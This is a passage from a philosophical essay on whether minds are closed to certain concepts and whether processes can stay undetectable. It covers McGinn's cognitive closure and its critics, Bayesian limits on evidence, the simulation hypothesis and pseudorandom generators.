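In his 2014 lecture he writes as though researchers had discovered this, but he cites no experiment, and there probably isn't one. The review *Are prime numbers special?* (2022) identifies only one study of prime numbers in any non-human animal, newly hatched chicks. The chicks spent an hour in front of a screen that showed 360 sets of 4, 6, 10 or 12 shapes. They then had five minutes to approach either a set of nine shapes or a set with a prime number of shapes, seven or eleven. They spent longer near the prime-numbered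 set.

The reviewers explain that nine shapes, like the earlier sets, can be divided into equal groups, while seven and eleven can't. Chicks in a familiar place tend to explore whatever looks new. The reviewers admit that the results don't directly show that the chicks were grouping the shapes. Even if they were, seeing that a set won't divide evenly is much less than having a concept of prime numbers that applies to 101 as well as to 7.

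The results would be hard to interpret even if somebody built the maze. A rat could learn by rote to turn at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, so the test would be whether it then turned at the eleventh and thirteenth without more training. Failure would be ambiguous too, because the rat might have lost track of its position. Boing Boing's *are you smarter than a rat* (2015) describes a maze with eleven arms, in which rats found food only if they visited every third arm. The psychologist Gene Brewer and his colleagues built a version for people, who did no better than the rats. Brewer said they managed about seven or eight arms and then lost track of where they were.

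Those people knew what "every third" means, so a rat that failed the prime maze might simply have lost count. *Can rats count?* (City University of Hong Kong, 2024) reports that rats have some sense of number. They still very likely have no concept of a prime, since that requires some idea of division. But the maze is a thought experiment that Chomsky uses to illustrate a conclusion he reached on other grounds.

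### Limits that come from cost

In his later essay McGinn treats closure as a contingent fact of biology. He extends the term to limits on perception, attention, memory, the length of sentence a person can follow, and the emotions they can feel. Omniscience involves no contradiction, he says, but it would take far too many resources, for much the same reason that Wolpert gave about the energy brains use. Animals are therefore closed "de facto not de jure", or in fact but not in principle.

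Vlerick and Boudry had described closure as a de jure claim. The two descriptions are compatible, because one kind of brain might be strictly unable to form some concept even though evolution could have produced a different brain. But the change of emphasis affects which minds the argument covers. Fodor's argument applies to any finite mind, whereas McGinn's applies to minds that evolved under tight resource limits, so it doesn't cover a machine whose builders can keep adding memory. Several items on McGinn's longer list also don't meet his own 1989 definition. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence doesn't lack a concept, and can usually follow the sentence after writing it down.

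Fodor, reviewing McGinn's book on consciousness for the London Review of Books, said that people may not be smart enough to solve the problem, or may be "smart in the wrong way". He thought these were perhaps equivalent, but they have different implications for other minds. A more capable mind of the same type could succeed if people just aren't smart enough, but it might also fail if they are smart in the wrong way. In that case, a less capable mind of another type might succeed.

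Fodor also asked how an explanation that only God could understand would differ from no explanation. The difference is clear in the mouse's case, because people have the explanation the mouse lacks. People have no one to ask about the explanations they lack themselves, so the claim that such explanations exist rests on a general belief that nature contains no miracles.

### What does not puzzle a monkey

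In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of the same book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) argues against McGinn that the monkey is a poor precedent. A monkey can't understand the answers physicists give about electrons, but it isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand the questions either. People do understand the questions about consciousness, and McGinn himself states them well. Dennett wants a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer.

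McGinn's 1989 paper gives no real example of a mind that can understand a problem but never its solution. Its Humean mind is imaginary. It notes that children often see a problem without being able to formulate its solution, but they can outgrow that limitation. The four-colour problem comes a little closer. A child can understand the question of whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. A 1976 proof showed that they are, but it relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and nobody can hold all of it in mind. Still, mathematicians know the answer and understand how the proof works, so the solution isn't out of their reach.

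Dennett also uses one of Chomsky's and Fodor's own claims against them. Both celebrate people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. This argument is less convincing, because anyone can follow the grammar of a sentence in a physics paper without knowing what it means. If a sentence were about a concept that people can't form, nobody would understand it, even if they could follow its grammar.

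Dennett's point about the monkey is good, but it applies only to problems that people already recognise. Electrons don't puzzle a monkey because it fails to detect them at all, and if people were in the same position with some process, it wouldn't puzzle them either. Wolpert gives the more extreme example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism with no concept of a question or an answer, and asks whether people lack something equally basic. Dennett's demand for an example can't settle this, because nobody could describe a question that people are unable to ask.

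### Theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. A mind may be unable to produce a true theory of something (representational closure), or it may have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively (psychological closure). Physicists can use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of subatomic particles very accurately, though hardly anybody feels at ease with a particle that is in two places at once. People can also intuitively grasp a false theory, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the earth.

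One objection to McGinn is that nearly all his evidence is about bafflement. He writes of a head that "spins in theoretical disarray" and concludes that people will never have the true theory. But physicists were baffled too, and they still arrived at quantum mechanics.

The distinction is sound, but the accusation is only partly fair. In the 1989 paper, McGinn calls the long history of failure "scarcely conclusive" and treats bafflement as a reason to look into closure, not as proof of it. His main argument is about whether we could get the concept needed to produce a theory, regardless of how the theory would feel to us. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and analysing the concept of experience won't reveal that either. He argues that studying the brain from outside won't provide the missing concept.

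The weak point of McGinn's argument is its assumption that concepts come only from perception and introspection. Physicists have the concept of curved space-time, though nobody perceived it or found it by introspection. Dennett adds that cognitive scientists already describe the mind at the level of software, between experience and nerve cells, which is roughly where McGinn says an explanation would have to be. Whether such descriptions explain consciousness is still disputed. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails, and accept that people may be unable to grasp some things, possibly including consciousness.

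A mind can understand a process, in the sense of being able to explain it and predict what would happen if it changed, without having a mental picture of it. A physicist can calculate the result of a modified experiment without being able to visualise anything in it. So psychological closure limits understanding less than the term suggests.

### Minds with tools

Boudry and colleagues object that writers on cognitive closure usually consider a single unaided brain. Dennett had said that the brains people are born with probably couldn't grasp even long division without pencil and paper. To pencil and paper, Boudry and colleagues add instruments, computers, metaphors and other people. They say that the scientific community understands every detail of the search for the Higgs boson, though no one person does.

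In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the earth 40,000 years ago. They notice that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

Metaphor is one tool that extends what people can understand. Newton explained orbits with a cannonball fired from a mountain top, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system, so one metaphor built on another. Students eventually discard the planetary atom, but only after it has helped them reach a better account. Specialists in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they have calculated it. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect progress near any limit to slow down and require more resources, but never to stop at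 a definite point. They want anyone who claims that a problem is permanently out of reach to show that no possible combination of tools would help.

Nobody could meet that demand, since it covers tools that don't exist yet. The demand is therefore a good answer to McGinn's confidence about consciousness, but it isn't evidence that tools can reach everything. Boudry and colleagues' examples are all successes, because a list of things that people once couldn't conceive of can include only things that somebody later conceived of. They accept that some parts of reality may stay out of reach.

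Instruments can also help people detect unknown processes. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a coated screen in his laboratory glowed when he switched on a discharge tube, although he had covered the tube with black card. He called the cause X-rays because he didn't know what it was. As with Mercury's orbit, an unexpected effect revealed a process that nobody yet had a concept for.

### Pencil, paper and universality

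The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anything else could understand. The philosopher David Albert, summarizing this view, wrote that a community that has learned to invent and test explanations has capacities that are, in the long run, "literally, mathematically, infinite". Chomsky replies to Albert that something infinite can still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek.

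A more specific argument for universality comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine, modelled on a person calculating on paper, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He showed that one such machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any other can. So a person with a pencil and enough paper and patience can compute anything a computer can. If thinking is a kind of computation, the person could also carry out the thinking of a far more capable mind, one step at a time, and the two would differ only in speed and memory. Boudry and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare other animals to adding machines and people to universal computers.

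Doing a computation by hand can take a great deal of paper and time. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, contains 175 billion numbers. To produce one word, or part of a word, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 350 billion operations. A person who did one operation every ten seconds and never slept would need about 110,000 years. Writing out the numbers alone, at a thousand to a sheet, would take a stack of paper about 17 kilometres high, roughly twice the height of Everest.

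If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, each would do about 44 operations, and the word would be ready in a little over seven minutes. But none of them would know why it was that word and not another, and neither would one person who did the whole calculation alone over 110,000 years.

John Searle made a related point in 1980 with an imaginary person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Some critics replied that the person, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the person still doesn't understand it. A defender of universality could say that understanding is itself a computation, which people could run in their own heads. But that computation would have to fit in a head, so the defender could no longer rely on unlimited paper.

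People also understand many things without following every step. Climate scientists can explain why more carbon dioxide warms the planet, though none of them could do a climate model's arithmetic by hand. Their explanation leaves out nearly all the detail and is short enough to learn. Universality guarantees that a person could carry out the steps of any computation, but not that a short explanation of it exists or that anyone would find it. It also doesn't determine which computation to carry out, so a mind able to run any program would still need some reason to run one about the process behind its observations.

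The premise that all thinking is computation of Turing's kind is also open to question. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Wolpert considers hypothetical machines that get the answer from an outside source, called an oracle. Such a machine could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, another machine could solve problems that this one can't, and so on without end. Nobody knows how to build even the first of these machines. If some mind worked like that, a person with unlimited paper could not reproduce its thinking.

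### Is human mathematics too narrow?

Wolpert suspects that this apparent universality is partly a human limitation. Every mathematical statement and proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Human language has the same form, and he supposes it developed for talk around the campfire and a few other purposes. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a form suited to those conversations also suited the whole of physical reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might be just as impressed with them, because they would describe everything it could find out.

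Wolpert finds another sign of this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes nearly all the others in terms of objects and the arrows between them. Many mathematicians admire how much follows from so little. He suggests that this simplicity may come from the people who made the mathematics.

One reason to doubt Wolpert is that in the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, and all the definitions picked out the same set of computations. An accident of notation would probably not have produced such agreement. But they were all humans writing finite strings of symbols, so Wolpert can say that they shared the limitation. It is hard to think of evidence that would settle the question, and he concedes that people may never be able to answer it definitively. He accepts that his own essay may be incomplete because it is also a finite string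 of symbols, but he does not consider that a reason to disbelieve it.

Mathematicians study infinitely long sentences and machines that no one could build. Wolpert says they do so through finite descriptions, which only "point at" such things. But these descriptions still let people say that infinitely long proofs may exist and work out some of what would follow, which is far more than an ant can do.

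Wolpert also thinks that things people can't conceive of might affect what they observe. The effects could be among the events that physicists call random, or the constants of nature that they call arbitrary. People would then observe the effects but attribute them to chance or brute fact. Any constant could be such an effect, but nothing about a constant shows whether it is.

He suggests several ways people might get past the limit. They might build a machine that goes beyond Turing's, or new aids to thought, some connected directly to the brain. They might learn to communicate with whales or extraterrestrials. Or they might produce biological or artificial successors with a wider range of concepts than humans have. He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years, and people could then "simply ask our question of them".

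People could detect a process they cannot conceive of if a reliable informant told them it was at work, because they would then have good grounds for believing in it. They would be like the person who hears that the moon's gravity causes the tides, but with less hope of finding out how. They would also need a reason to trust the informant on a subject where they couldn't check the answer. The informant might be able to teach them the concept, in which case it was never closed to people in McGinn's sense.

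### Missing a concept and missing a process

A mind that is closed to a process can't understand it. It can't fully identify the process either, because picking out the right cause from the possible ones requires being able to think of it. At best it can use a description such as "whatever is turning Mercury's orbit". The arguments of Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn apply to understanding and identification but not to detection, since even the Humean mind can tell that something needs explaining.

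Vlerick and Boudry's distinction concerns only understanding, and Dennett's reply is about processes that somebody has already detected. Even if the universality argument worked, and people could understand any explanation and consider any candidate cause, they would still need evidence that there was a cause to look for. When a process noticeably affects an instrument, the tools that Boudry and colleagues describe can provide this evidence, as Röntgen's screen did. Wolpert's argument about language and mathematics is also mainly about understanding. Only his suggestion that people may lack something as basic as the idea of a question gives a reason to doubt that they could detect a process, and his only example of such a lack is the paramecium.

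Lacking a concept is therefore a poor explanation for failing to detect a process. Röntgen saw the screen glow before he had any concept of X-rays. If the screen had stayed dark, even a mind with every concept would have noticed nothing.

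## Hidden causes that leave the observations unchanged

A process can operate without changing anything an observer could ever see. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they give every possible observation the same probability, including the results of experiments nobody has done yet.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows what follows from this. It is simplest in terms of odds:

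odds afterwards = odds before × P(data | process) / P(data | no process)

The fraction compares how probable the data were on each hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden process exists, or odds of 1 to 99. If the process and its absence predict exactly the same data, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99. A thousand more observations wouldn't change the odds, because each would multiply them by 1. A far more capable reasoner who started at 1 per cent would also stay at 1 per cent.

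Even a slight difference in the predictions changes this. If each independent observation favours the process by a factor of 1.01, a thousand observations multiply the odds by 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 212 to 1, a probability of about 99.5 per cent. On average, each toss of a coin that lands heads 57 per cent of the time favours bias by about the same factor of 1.01. A coin that lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time provides far less evidence per toss, because tails come up nearly as often as heads and count against the bias. Raising the probability that this coin is biased from 1 to 50 per cent would take about 92,000 tosses.

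A more capable mind could be better than people at working out what each hypothesis predicts and at thinking of experiments to tell the hypotheses apart. But this helps only if the hypotheses make different predictions.

### Bread, cheese and shopping trips

An observer can tell some hypotheses apart only by interfering with what it observes. For example, a mouse that checks a shelf once a day might find fresh cheese on half of all days, fresh bread on half of all days, and both or neither on 82 per cent of days. The sight of cheese may prompt the householder to put out bread, or the sight of bread may prompt them to put out cheese. Or both may depend on shopping trips that the mouse never sees. If the householder shops on half of all days, and each item independently appears with a probability of 90 per cent after a trip and 10 per cent otherwise, the probability of finding both or neither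 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. All three explanations can produce exactly the same pattern, so the mouse could watch the shelf for ever without finding out which is true.

An intervention could distinguish them. Suppose the mouse could toss a coin to decide whether to add or remove cheese. If cheese prompts bread, the two will still match on 82 per cent of days. Otherwise they will match only half the time, because the coin toss that determines the cheese has no connection with the bread. Doing the same with the bread would show whether bread prompts cheese. If changing either food has no effect on the other, something else must link the two, and the mouse has detected a hidden common cause. It has not identified that cause, since a delivery van could produce the same pattern as a shopping trip. Blaisdell's rats may have made a simple inference of this kind when they expected less food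 after sounding the tone themselves.

Researchers often can't intervene in what they study. Astronomers can't move a galaxy, and medical researchers can't order randomly chosen people to smoke. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A hidden trait could explain all of this difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait. Their reply showed that a common cause would have consequences researchers could look for, though it did not rule one out.

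Physicists had a similar dispute about pairs of particles that give correlated results when measured far apart. Albert Einstein suspected that the particles carried hidden properties from their common source. Many physicists thought no experiment could settle the matter until John Bell showed in 1964 that one could.

A later version of Bell's idea is a game. Two devices, too far apart to signal in time, each receive question A or question B at random and answer yes or no. They win if their answers agree, except when both receive question B, in which case their answers must differ. Devices that follow instructions from a common source can win at most 75 per cent of the time. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 per cent, and experiments have beaten the 75 per cent limit. Bell had found an observable difference between hypotheses that had seemed equivalent, and a more capable mind might well find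 other such differences that people have missed.

Bell's result did not rule out every hidden cause. In a theory that David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have exact positions, and a wave that instantly links distant places guides their movements. The theory gives the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so physicists who prefer one must do so for reasons other than its predictions.

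Such experiments also assume that the hidden process does not control the random choices. If the household controlled how the mouse's coin landed, the tosses could produce any pattern.

### A known rule and a short forecast

The mouse on the shelf could predict bread from cheese without knowing what linked them. With chaos, an observer may understand a process completely and still be unable to predict it for long. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole number in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Anyone can understand the rule, but each doubling also doubles any error in the number. If someone knows the starting number to within one part in a million, the error is as large as the whole range after about 20 steps, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. In general:

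number of steps ≈ log₂(1 / starting error)

A measurement a thousand times more precise therefore extends the forecast by only ten steps. Physicists have measured the electron's magnetism to about one part in ten trillion, among the most precise measurements ever made. Starting from an error that small, the forecast would last about 43 steps.

Weather is the usual real example. Heninger and Johnson say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess based on local historical records. Better instruments extend the forecast slightly, but quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the starting state, and chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects ordinary events. They argue that this would limit even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power. It could often still predict the statistics,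 as climate scientists do, although in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

Readers of the essay objected that people cope with the weather without an exact forecast, by preparing for whatever comes. One reader also described chaotic systems as "steerable", because someone who knew a system's state well enough could redirect it with very small pushes.

Steering of this kind would be hard to detect. If somebody controlled the weather with pushes too small for forecasters to measure, the weather a month later would be different, but the forecasters would not know what it would have been without the pushes. They could notice only if the long-run statistics changed, for example if one farm got far more rain than its neighbours year after year.

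### Gorillas in a reserve

The physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera (2003), in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*, suggests that people could be living inside an advanced civilisation without knowing it. She compares them to mountain gorillas, which do not know they are a protected species in a reserve in an African country. A much older and more intelligent species could similarly regard the earth as a nature reserve in one small province of its territory.

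In a calculation by the physicist Ken Olum, all but one in 100 million intelligent individuals belonged to a very large civilisation. If humans are typical, they should belong to one too, but they don't appear to. Gato-Rivera, also a physicist, explains this with two proposals. Her Subanthropic Principle is that humans are not typical, because most intelligent observers belong to civilisations hundreds of thousands or millions of years more evolved than ours. Her Undetectability Conjecture is that advanced civilisations generally camouflage their planets for fear of aggressors, so outsiders detect no sign of them and receive distorted data.

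The conjecture is about hiding from outsiders. To explain why people inside such a civilisation would know nothing about it, she adds that if its members had high ethical standards, they would leave primitive species to develop on their own.

The gorilla example supports only part of this conjecture. Nobody camouflages the reserve, and some of the gorillas regularly see rangers and tourists. The gorillas don't understand what a country is, but a much more intelligent gorilla could follow a ranger home and begin to find out. If the conjecture is true, somebody has altered the evidence, and greater intelligence helps only if the camouflage has flaws.

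In a comparison closer to the gorillas, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) suggests in *Imagining the Alien* that alien technology might be as unrecognisable to people as a passenger jet is to primates below. The primates can still see the jet, however. Djorgovski also notes that any civilisation that uses energy gives off waste heat, which astronomers can search for, though stars surrounded by dust give off similar radiation. A civilisation with perfect camouflage would have to disguise its heat as well.

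Gato-Rivera complains that astronomers assume that nobody is manipulating their data, and then conclude from the data that nobody is there. She is right that this is an assumption, but while a failed search makes hidden civilisations more probable, it raises the probability that there are none in the same proportion. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nearby advanced civilisations are absent, hidden or making no effort to hide, and that astronomers would have had an even chance of finding an unhidden one by now. After a search that finds nothing, the probabilities are 40 per cent for absent, 40 per cent for hidden and 20 per cent for unhidden. Further searches of this kind could not distinguish hidden civilisations from absent ones.

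### Why a perfect simulation leaves no evidence

Whoever ran a simulated world could control far more than what telescopes show. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, those that survive hardly ever run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in one. He reasoned that if such simulations were common, simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated people with similar experiences.

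Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says the argument does not show which of its three propositions is true, though he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability". The argument also doesn't show that a simulation would be undetectable. It assumes that people can't tell from their own experience whether they are simulated, which is why it relies on the relative numbers of simulated and non-simulated people.

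In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers things that people might offer as proof that their world is not simulated, such as a forest, a beloved cat or the kindness of their friends. None of these would be proof, because a good enough simulation would send the brain exactly the same signals. In a 2022 interview, Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he adds that a perfect simulation, which reproduces physics exactly, is almost by definition observationally indistinguishable from the world it simulates.

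Evidence that we *are* in a simulation is easier to imagine. Chalmers suggests that the simulators could lift the Sydney Harbour Bridge and turn it upside down, or show people the source code. This would probably convince him, although he admits that wizards in a magical world could do the same. Some versions of the simulation hypothesis therefore predict events that nobody has seen. Each day without such an event is slight evidence against simulators who tend to reveal themselves, but not against those who stay hidden.

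Some philosophers deny that people inside and outside a simulation have the same evidence. If I see a wooden desk, they say, the desk itself is part of my evidence, and a simulated person has no wooden desk to see. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that whether I have the desk as evidence is part of what I am trying to find out. This seems right as far as detection is concerned, because even if the two people have different evidence, neither can use the difference to tell whether they are in a simulation.

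### Looking for a grid

People inside an imperfect simulation might be able to detect it, and three physicists have proposed a way to look. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. These simulations cover volumes a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) examines what people would observe if somebody were simulating the whole universe on a cubic grid by the simplest of these methods.

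A cubic grid differs by direction, since its points are further apart along a diagonal than along an edge. The grid would be far too fine for this to have much effect on particles of ordinary energy. But the highest-energy cosmic rays might arrive from some directions more than others, in a pattern matching the symmetry of a cube.

A grid would also limit how much energy any particle could have. Beane and colleagues used the energies of detected cosmic rays to calculate that the points could be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the grid is much finer than that, the test fails, because the most energetic rays lose energy in collisions with radiation left over from the early universe, and that would hide the pattern.

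Beane and colleagues admit that better simulation methods, which physicists already use, would remove most of the signs they looked for. They still think discovery is always possible in principle, because simulators with finite resources would have to leave some space between the points of their grid. Bostrom replies that simulators would have little reason to cover the whole universe with a uniform grid when they could generate plausible impressions for the people inside. They could also alter the readings on people's instruments. Beane and colleagues' argument works only if the simulators calculate everything on a grid and don't alter the results.

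*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, also mentions rounding errors in the laws of physics and shortcuts that might appear to us as quantum effects. Beane and colleagues had suggested that the small observed value of the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space, might be a rounding error by someone who meant to enter zero. They add that nobody can currently test this. Finding a grid or a rounding error would be an extraordinary discovery, but it would not show that there were simulators, because space might simply be a grid.

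### Attempts to rule simulations out

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) tried to show that a simulation of our world would need too much energy. He used physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold and how much energy is needed to process that information. Simulating the visible universe down to the smallest scale in physics would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating only the earth in the same detail would require converting a cluster of stars into energy to begin.

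He then considered a coarser simulation of the earth, just detailed enough to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos passing through the planet. Storing the data would take only about as much energy as the sun gives off in two minutes. But even a black hole working as the fastest possible computer would need a geologically long time to simulate one second.

Vazza accepts that simulators in a universe with very different physics might be able to simulate ours. He compares people to conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who could never work out from their maze that gravity exists. This concession seriously weakens his argument, because his limits apply only if the simulators' physics resembles ours, and we could not check that from inside a simulation. If we are in one, the physics we know belongs to it, and we may be unable to infer from that physics anything about what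 the simulators can do.

Bostrom's main objection is that a simulator wouldn't need to simulate the whole earth in such detail. It could leave out the earth's interior and fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked. Edge and Brown make the same objection in a 2026 commentary on Vazza's paper, which they summarise in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They compare the world to a video game, which shows a wall without simulating its molecules. They also cite an estimate that people process only about ten bits of information a second. That figure could be misleading, because a simulator would have to be ready for anything people might look at next and make all their records agree later.

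Vazza thinks that this need for consistency would soon force simulators back to a computationally demanding model of the whole planet. Edge and Brown say he asserts this without argument. Chalmers (2024) gives part of an argument in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. Suppose someone simulates only New York. A New Yorker who comes home from San Francisco has detailed memories that must have come from somewhere, and may talk to friends in California by video. Chalmers finds it hard to see how this could work without simulating much of the world outside the city. But simulating the world's people and places is still much less work than simulating every particle, so his argument doesn't establish Vazza's conclusion.

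In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that no computer, however powerful, could simulate our universe. They start from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules of a certain kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They conclude that a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, can reach. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would always leave something out.

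Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer doesn't have to prove everything about a process to run it. Redden's example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. No program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but a computer can always work out the next step. The reply is convincing. Faizal and colleagues would need to show that getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving a problem that no computer can solve. They suggest that nature contains something beyond computation, but the existence of unprovable truths doesn't establish this.

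In his preprint *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), Wolpert finds that simulations could be even stranger than Bostrom supposed. He combines a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which allows a program to use its own code, with the assumption that computers can reproduce any physical process. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), universes could simulate one another in a closed loop. People who simulated a universe could not be sure that they were not also inside the simulation they had made. The result concerns what programs can do, so it doesn't answer Vazza's point about energy.

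### What an untestable hypothesis is worth

Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* objects that the question is not scientific, because there is no objective way to test it. Bayes' rule supports part of this objection for a perfect simulation. If the simulation hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations as its rival, those observations cannot make it more probable relative to that rival. They cannot make it less probable either, so someone who started at 1 per cent has no grounds for moving to zero.

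An observer must still estimate the starting probability. Chalmers arrives at 1 per cent in his reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that simulated brains would be conscious and that anybody would want to make many of them. If each doubt has even a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken, and the two are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. A more capable mind might reach a much better estimate by thinking harder about brains and the motives of simulators.

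Bostrom adds that observations could provide indirect evidence on the question. If humanity came close to being able to run such simulations without meeting any great danger, early extinction would look less likely and his other two possibilities more likely. People could therefore learn something about how common simulations are without finding a flaw in their own world.

It is reasonable to give any particular untestable story a low starting probability, because anybody can invent a million of them, with different simulators, zookeepers or demons behind the same observations. If no two of these stories can be true together, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so on average each has at most a one in a million chance of being true. Their combined probability could still be large, so a person could consistently think it quite likely that some undetectable process is at work and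 that any particular description of it is almost certainly wrong.

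## Patterns that exist but cost too much computation to find

Unlike a perfect simulation, which leaves no trace in the data, some processes leave a complete trace that takes more computation to find than any observer could carry out. The clearest examples come from cryptography, where people build such processes on purpose.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a much longer string. The long string follows a short rule, yet no feasible computation can tell it from a series of coin flips.

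### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers make this precise with a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks a random seed, runs the generator and gives the player the output. If it lands tails, the player gets a string of the same length, with each bit set by a coin toss. The player knows how the generator works but not the seed, and may run any feasible test on the string before saying how it was made.

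The generator passes if no such test does noticeably better than guessing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard condition, which in slightly simpler notation is:

|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)| < ε(k)

Here s is a random seed of k bits, G is the generator, and G(s) is the longer string of n bits that it makes from the seed. The string u consists of n coin flips. D is the player's test, a program that outputs 1 for "generated" and 0 for "coin flips". The left side is the difference between how often D outputs 1 on generated strings and how often it does so on coin flips. On the right, ε(k) is an amount that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power of 1/k as the seed gets longer.

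A flawed generator might produce ones 51 per cent of the time. A million of its bits would contain about 510,000 ones, whereas the number of heads in a million coin flips is rarely more than 1,500 away from 500,000. A player who counted the ones would nearly always win.

The condition covers every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, including tests nobody has thought of yet. A superintelligence limited to such tests would do no better than anyone else.

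Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a player who can't distinguish the generated strings from coin flips can't predict them either, and vice versa. Suppose some test can tell a generated string from coin flips. If we replace the generated bits with coin flips one at a time, starting from the end, at least one replacement must change the test's answers. The test therefore responds to whether that particular bit came from the generator, and the player can use it to guess the bit from the earlier ones. An observer of a pseudorandom string can neither predict it nor detect the process behind it, whereas the mice in the feeding experiments could predict their meals without detecting what brought them.

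### One-way functions

Whether such generators exist depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplication is a likely example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* recounts how Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali built the first generators of this kind from powers and remainders. A toy version uses the prime number 13 and a secret starting number, say 5. Two to the power of 5 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 13. Each remainder becomes the next exponent, so the next step is two to the power of 6, which leaves 12, and the following remainders are 1, 2, 4, 3, 8 and 9. The generator outputs 1 for each remainder up to 6 and 0 for each larger one,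 which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

Anyone can break the toy example by trying every starting number. With a prime several hundred digits long, each step is still quick, but working backwards requires finding which power leaves a given remainder. No known method makes that feasible on an ordinary computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do it, so what is feasible depends partly on the observer's type of computer.

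*A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. The proof that a generator gives a one-way function is short. If someone could feasibly work back from a generator's output to a seed, they could tell that output from coin flips by trying to find a seed for the string they were given, because a long string of coin flips almost never has one. The harder half is building a generator from an arbitrary one-way function, whose output may look nothing like coin flips.

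### A gigabyte from 128 bits

A program can expand a 128-bit seed into a gigabyte (eight billion bits) of random-looking data. A common method is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. A laptop can do this in seconds. Finzi and colleagues mention that JAX, a machine-learning library, generates its random numbers in much the same way.

An observer with unlimited computation could find the pattern by trying all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible seeds. Checking each one is easy, since the first 32 bytes of output are almost certainly enough to rule out a wrong seed. But at 10¹⁸ trials a second, the search would take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years. Adding one bit to the seed doubles the search time but adds almost no work for the maker.

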